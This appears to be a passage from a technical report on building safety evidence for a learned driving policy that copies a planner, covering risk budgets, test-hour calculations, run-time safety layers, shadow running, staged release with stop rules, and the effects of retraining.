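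This argument is convincing for very rare events, but much less so for a late yield in a dense merge. Suppose the policy causes a collision in one of every 100,000 such merges. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each make 20 dense merges a day would then have a collision about every five days. Monitoring would reveal the problem within weeks, after several crashes. But 300,000 simulated merges would have a 95% chance of revealing it, and at one minute each, a thousand computers could run them in five hours. If the simulation is realistic enough to show the failure, the manufacturer has no good reason to wait for crashes on public roads to reveal it.

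Monitoring would also be more useful if it detected near misses, because one collision in 100,000 merges probably comes with many more close calls. The European Commission is studying warning signs of this kind. Two of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, were tested on recordings of everyday driving that include 1,402 crashes. Judged by distance, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Judged by time to collision, it did so 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

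That is useful for comparing fleets or software versions, although most individual alarms would still be false because crashes are rare. Manufacturers would also need a separate baseline for dense traffic, where short distances are normal, to notice if a new version of the policy started yielding late.

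## What evidence would justify putting the learned policy in a vehicle?

The manufacturer's argument that its vehicle is safe has to cover the learned policy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out one established way to build that part of the argument. Developers first decide what the network is responsible for and write its safety requirements, then assemble evidence about its data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each of these six stages, they use the evidence to fill in a template argument. If verification shows that the network misses a requirement, they go back to an earlier stage.

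Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for classifiers such as pedestrian detectors. Behaviour cloning is also supervised learning, so most of the method fits, but a driving policy's errors change the situations it encounters next. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) address this in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which adapts AMLAS to policies trained by trial and error. They point out that safe behaviour is hard to define for a single action in a single state, so engineers should analyse whole sequences. In their method, an independent team also writes the verification plan. A policy that copies a planner needs both versions of AMLAS, because its training data are recorded decisions and its failures develop over many steps.

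AMLAS's criteria for training data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For a policy that imitates a planner, accuracy means that the planner's decisions were right, and balance means that the data contain enough dense traffic. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Engineers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) knew of no generally effective way to set that level.

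*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a driving policy that imitates a planner. The case is a useful example of the format, but a vehicle on the road needs a broader argument, because this one applies only inside the CARLA simulator and focuses mainly on whether SimLingo obeys safe instructions and refuses dangerous ones.

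### Four claims

| Claim | Main evidence | Strongest objection | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner drives acceptably in the stated ODD | The planner's closed-loop crash rate in each class of situation, and searches for crashes it could have avoided | The planner may have driven only in simulation, among simulated people | Avoidable crashes inside the ODD that are common enough to exceed the planner's permitted rate |
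| The copy adds no more than a stated risk in each class of situation | Closed-loop runs of the policy, with the planner run on every failure for comparison | The failures may belong to a class that nobody listed | More unsafe proposals than the budget for that class allows |
| The run-time layer catches a stated share of unsafe proposals | Tests on independent unsafe proposals, with realistic sensor errors | The proposals that engineers collect may be easier to catch than those the policy makes on the road | A group of misses with one cause, such as cyclists that neither the policy nor the layer detects |
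| The vehicle stays within the tested conditions | Onboard checks of road, weather, speed and traffic, and records from the fleet | People may drive differently on a new road that meets every ODD condition | Gaps tighter than any in the tests, or more dense traffic than the budget assumed |

The planner needs its own evidence of safety because the second claim covers only the risk that copying adds. If the planner causes a collision every 10,000 hours in dense traffic, a policy that copies it perfectly is also dangerous.

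For the last claim, AMLAS requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind their tests and to reduce the risk when an assumption fails. In one of its examples, a car whose pedestrian detector is meant for daylight measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. A car could similarly measure traffic density, and leave the motorway or refuse a merge when the gaps are smaller than those in the tests. Detecting that drivers in a new city are less willing to make room would be much harder.

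### A risk budget for dense traffic

The second and third claims need numbers. Suppose the manufacturer allows the copy to add one collision from dense traffic per 100 million driving hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Even if each collision killed somebody, the added death rate would be a tenth of the EU's indicative figure. In an illustrative calculation for a traffic-jam system, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assumes 900 injuries and deaths per billion hours of manual driving, about 90 times the rate allowed here.

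If dense traffic fills 2% of driving hours and the run-time layer catches 99% of unsafe proposals, the budget works out as follows:

10⁻⁸ / 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ extra collisions per dense-traffic hour

5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ unsafe proposals per dense-traffic hour

The policy is therefore allowed at most one unsafe proposal per 20,000 hours of dense traffic. A proposal is unsafe if following it would lead to a collision in a situation the planner would have handled safely. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the policy meets this limit takes about 60,000 independent hours of dense traffic without an unsafe proposal.

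Collecting 60,000 hours of dense traffic would take 3 million hours of ordinary driving, since only 2% of ordinary driving is in dense traffic. A thousand computers could simulate the same amount in 60 hours at real-time speed. Without credit for the run-time layer, the requirement rises to 6 million dense-traffic hours. If the layer catches only 95% of failures, roughly what SafetyNet's results suggested, the requirement is 300,000 hours.

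*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers dividing an overall limit into smaller ones in this way, among other approaches to reducing the amount of testing, but warns that such approaches can oversimplify scenarios or omit important risks. Here, the result depends on whether the 2%, the 99% and the definition of an unsafe proposal are right. In a city with five times as much dense traffic, the extra risk per driving hour would be five times as high.

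The budget also has to include collisions that the layer causes. If one in 1,000 hard stops in dense traffic leads to a collision, a layer that brakes hard once every 2,000 hours in such traffic uses up the entire allowance. For many vehicles, this limit on hard braking could be harder to meet than the limit on unsafe proposals.

### Why 60,000 hours may not be enough

The calculation assumes that the hours are independent. Suppose a test fleet drives 300 hours on each of 200 slip roads, and whether the policy fails depends mostly on the shape of the road. The test then provides closer to 200 independent samples than 60,000. If there are no failures, we can conclude only that the policy would fail on fewer than about 1.5% of slip roads.

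A long run of tests without failures can even reduce confidence in the software, as Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports and calculates the lowest confidence compatible with them. If the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent, thousands of successes in a row may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests repeated the same easy conditions. The second explanation can become more likely as the run gets longer. Engineers can counter it by spreading the tests over many roads, times and drivers, and by reporting how many of each they used.

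Under the usual calculation, one unsafe proposal raises the requirement from 60,000 hours to about 95,000. If engineers change the software to fix the fault, they are then testing a different system, so they can't simply add 35,000 hours to the old total.

### Evidence for the 99%

The 300 independent unsafe proposals needed to support a 1% miss rate are hard to collect. A policy that just meets its limit makes one every 20,000 hours, so collecting 300 from its own driving would take 6 million hours in dense traffic, the same amount of testing that the layer was supposed to make unnecessary.

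Engineers therefore have to get unsafe proposals from other sources, such as stress tests or earlier versions of the policy, and those proposals may be unrepresentative. An early version might steer toward parked cars, which any layer would detect, while the finished policy fails only when it misses a motorcycle that the layer also misses. A fair test would group the failures by cause, report the layer's miss rate for each group, and use the highest rate in the budget unless there is good evidence about how common each cause is.

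If engineers establish the policy's limit and the layer's limit with 95% confidence each, their confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%, because either claim could be wrong. To be 95% confident that both hold, they need about 74,000 hours and 370 unsafe proposals.

The layer can fail by accepting a dangerous plan or by rejecting a safe one, and its records have to show which occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that works perfectly for a long time and then fails once, and calculate how many further successes a sceptical assessor needs to regain 95% confidence. In one case, an assessor who distinguishes the two types of failure needs about a thousand times as many successes as one who doesn't. If the assessor can't rule out that one type almost never happens in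 a good monitor, no number of successes is enough.

Their examples use failure rates far lower than the ones in this budget, so the factor of a thousand doesn't apply here, but the advice to record the type of each failure still does. Suppose the layer checks 50,000 plans, misses two dangerous ones and raises two false alarms. Its error rate is 0.008%, but if only ten of the plans were dangerous, it missed a fifth of them.

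It can also be hard to tell whether the layer was right. Engineers can observe the outcome when it accepts a plan, but when it brakes, they have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad note that the result depends on the simulation model, and their calculations leave out the resulting uncertainty.

### Shadow running

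The first stage on the road is shadow running, in which the policy receives live sensor data and records what it would do while another driver controls the car. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after offline tests, simulator stress tests and replays, and before a small release.

Ideally, the planner would run alongside the policy. If the planner is too slow or needs information that the car lacks, a person drives instead. Engineers later reconstruct the positions of other road users from the recordings and run the planner on them.

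Shadow running tests the policy on real camera images in real traffic. It can show whether the onboard computer keeps up and how often the layer would have rejected a harmless plan. It also measures how much of the driving is in dense traffic, which had to be assumed in the budget.

*Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation* describes running an automated system in customers' cars to use some of the billions of kilometres they drive each year. The difficulty it identifies is that these tests are open-loop, meaning the system's decisions have no effect on the car. Suppose a driver merges into a small gap while the policy proposes to wait. Nobody can find out whether the policy would have found another gap or got stuck at the end of the slip road. If the policy proposes to go and the driver waits, nobody can find out whether the car behind would have made room.

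During shadow running, the policy's small steering errors can't build up, because the human driver keeps the car where a competent driver would put it. So 60,000 hours of clean shadow running would not meet the budget's requirement, which concerns the situations the policy itself creates.

Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2021) develop a partial remedy in *A Needle in a Haystack*. They replay a recording in simulation, and when the system under test departs significantly from the human driver's behavior, they replace the recorded road users with models that can react. Engineers can then continue simulating the merge from the point where the two diverge. As in any other simulation, the result then depends on how realistically the simulated road users make room.

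### Supervised driving and limited release

Under supervision, the policy controls the car and a trained driver can take over. Other people now react to what the policy does, and its errors can accumulate. However, a good safety driver takes over before the outcome is clear, so evidence is missing for the most informative moments. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without the takeover. A cautious rule is to assume that the policy's proposed action was unsafe at every takeover in dense traffic until such a simulation shows otherwise.

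The next stage is driving without a supervisor on a few roads. As *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes, only large-scale use can resolve the uncertainty that remains by this stage, but that uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. A small release limits the harm if the safety estimate is wrong.

Suppose 100 cars each spend an hour a day in dense traffic for 90 days, or 9,000 hours. If the policy and layer just meet the budget, the expected number of extra collisions is 0.0045. If the rate is 100 times higher than engineers believe, the expected number is 0.45. With the same error, a fleet of 10,000 cars would have about 45 extra collisions over the same period.

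Engineers should set stop rules before the release starts, while nobody has a result to defend. A policy exactly at the budget's limit would make 0.45 unsafe proposals on average in those 9,000 hours. A rule that pauses the release after the second unsafe proposal would stop that policy about 7.5% of the time, and a policy ten times worse about 94% of the time. Waiting for a third would reduce these figures to about 1% and 83%. The earlier pause seems worth the extra false alarms.

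An extra collision should stop the release at once, because a system within the budget would have less than a 0.5% chance of causing one. Evidence that the layer missed an unsafe proposal and another driver prevented the crash should also stop it at once. If the problem is confined to one place, the company may be able to switch the system off only there, an option that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* includes.

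If the policy passes this stage, the company can add cars or new conditions. Changing one at a time makes it easier to find the cause when results get worse. Salako and Muhammad describe a related approach, confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period that follows.

The tests have to use the same configuration as the release. *DriveAnchor* (2026) reports that its learned policy runs on thousands of vehicles in dozens of cities, but its published road tests and videos come from a demonstration setup without the rule-based fallback used in production. Such tests can show how well the policy drives by itself, but they provide no evidence about the fallback.

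### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's unusually detailed account of its own process, lists twelve criteria for deciding whether a version of the company's driving system is ready. Some concern the development process, such as cybersecurity and whether engineers have verified every requirement. Others concern driving, and three of these are directly relevant to a policy copied from a planner and used in dense traffic.

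*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in simulated conflicts that other road users start. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a good result in one group can't offset a bad one in another.

Waymo predicts the collision rate from real and simulated collisions and near misses, separates them by severity, and compares the predicted rate with an adjusted human benchmark. It also checks whether the new version is worse than earlier ones. A third criterion limits improper stops and slow driving, including delays to other vehicles, so a policy that waits indefinitely to merge would fail it.

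The twelve criteria are meant to work for any technology and are based on the vehicle's behaviour. None of them measures how closely the Student network matches its Teacher.

The specialist responsible for each method writes a report on the new version. A committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides how fast to introduce the version, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. No formula combines the criteria. Favarò and colleagues say that failing one criterion rarely determines the decision, although single events have blocked releases.

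The criteria, the chain of responsibility and several test methods are public. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. It also gives no results for any release. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the process tests the right things, but not whether a given version passed.

Waymo publishes crash data from its driverless service, which outsiders can use to check the outcome, but these data can't confirm a budget as small as the one above. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 200 million miles is 10 million hours, and showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 300 million hours without an event. Crash data also don't separate the risk that copying adds from the risk already in the Teacher.

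### What survives retraining

According to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles. AMLAS also requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. But they don't have to redo all the evidence each time, because retraining the policy affects some of it much more than the rest.

| Evidence | After retraining the policy |
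|---|---|
| Tests of the planner | Still valid if the planner and ODD are the same |
| Measurements of traffic, and checks of the simulator against real driving | Still valid until traffic or the sensors change |
| Scenarios that earlier versions failed | Still useful as tests, but the old results lapse |
| Failure-free hours of the policy | Lapse as direct evidence for the new version |
| The layer's catch rate | Needs new tests, because the new policy may make different mistakes |
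| Crash record of the fleet | Describes the old version, and serves as a baseline for the new one |

The catch rate is easy to overlook because the layer's own software may be unchanged. If the layer relies on the policy's perception of the road, retraining also changes the layer's input.

Failure-free hours logged before retraining no longer count as evidence afterwards, because retraining can do a lot of unnoticed damage. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two policies that had learned from human driving, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of nuPlan scenes, one group after another. They compared each updated policy with the version it would replace. In the 24 main runs, no updated policy was measurably better in closed loop.

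The open-loop results were misleading. For PlanTF, the average distance from the human's path improved in 6 of 12 runs, but every closed-loop score fell in all 12. A company that approved updates based on open-loop error would have released six policies that drove worse than the one already in its cars.

In one set of runs, a single update to PlanTF changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group it was learning, but the overall pass rate moved by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore recommend counting the scenarios that the old version passed and the new one fails. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers also produce different results on some scenarios, so engineers need to know how large that difference is before they attribute changes to the new data.

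Some of the damage is preventable. In one run, Diffusion Planner's closed-loop score fell from 0.823 to 0.318, mostly during the update on the last group. When the training also included 512 stored examples from each earlier group, the score was 0.828. But on a larger set of scenarios, this version scored slightly below the original, 0.820 against 0.851.

These experiments make it unreasonable to assume that a new version is at least as safe as the old one. They don't show that updates usually make policies worse, because they used particular training recipes and the main test had only 56 scenarios from the groups in training, too few to detect small improvements.

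That assumption affects how much old evidence should count. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate this in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* for a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before. They leave software updates to future work, and an assessor would need evidence to be 90% confident that a retrained policy is no more dangerous than the old one.

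Changing the planner has wider effects than changing the policy, because the planner's own test results also stop being valid. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers of large models may update them without notice, so the version in the safety case is no longer the one in use. A carmaker that uses such a model as its planner can require the supplier by contract to keep the approved version available and announce changes.

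A company that updates its policy every month can repeat 60,000 hours of simulated dense traffic for each version, but not 60,000 hours on the road. It can run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one, then release it to a small part of the fleet under the same stop rules. The old version should stay installed until this limited release is over, and engineers should test switching back to it before the release begins.
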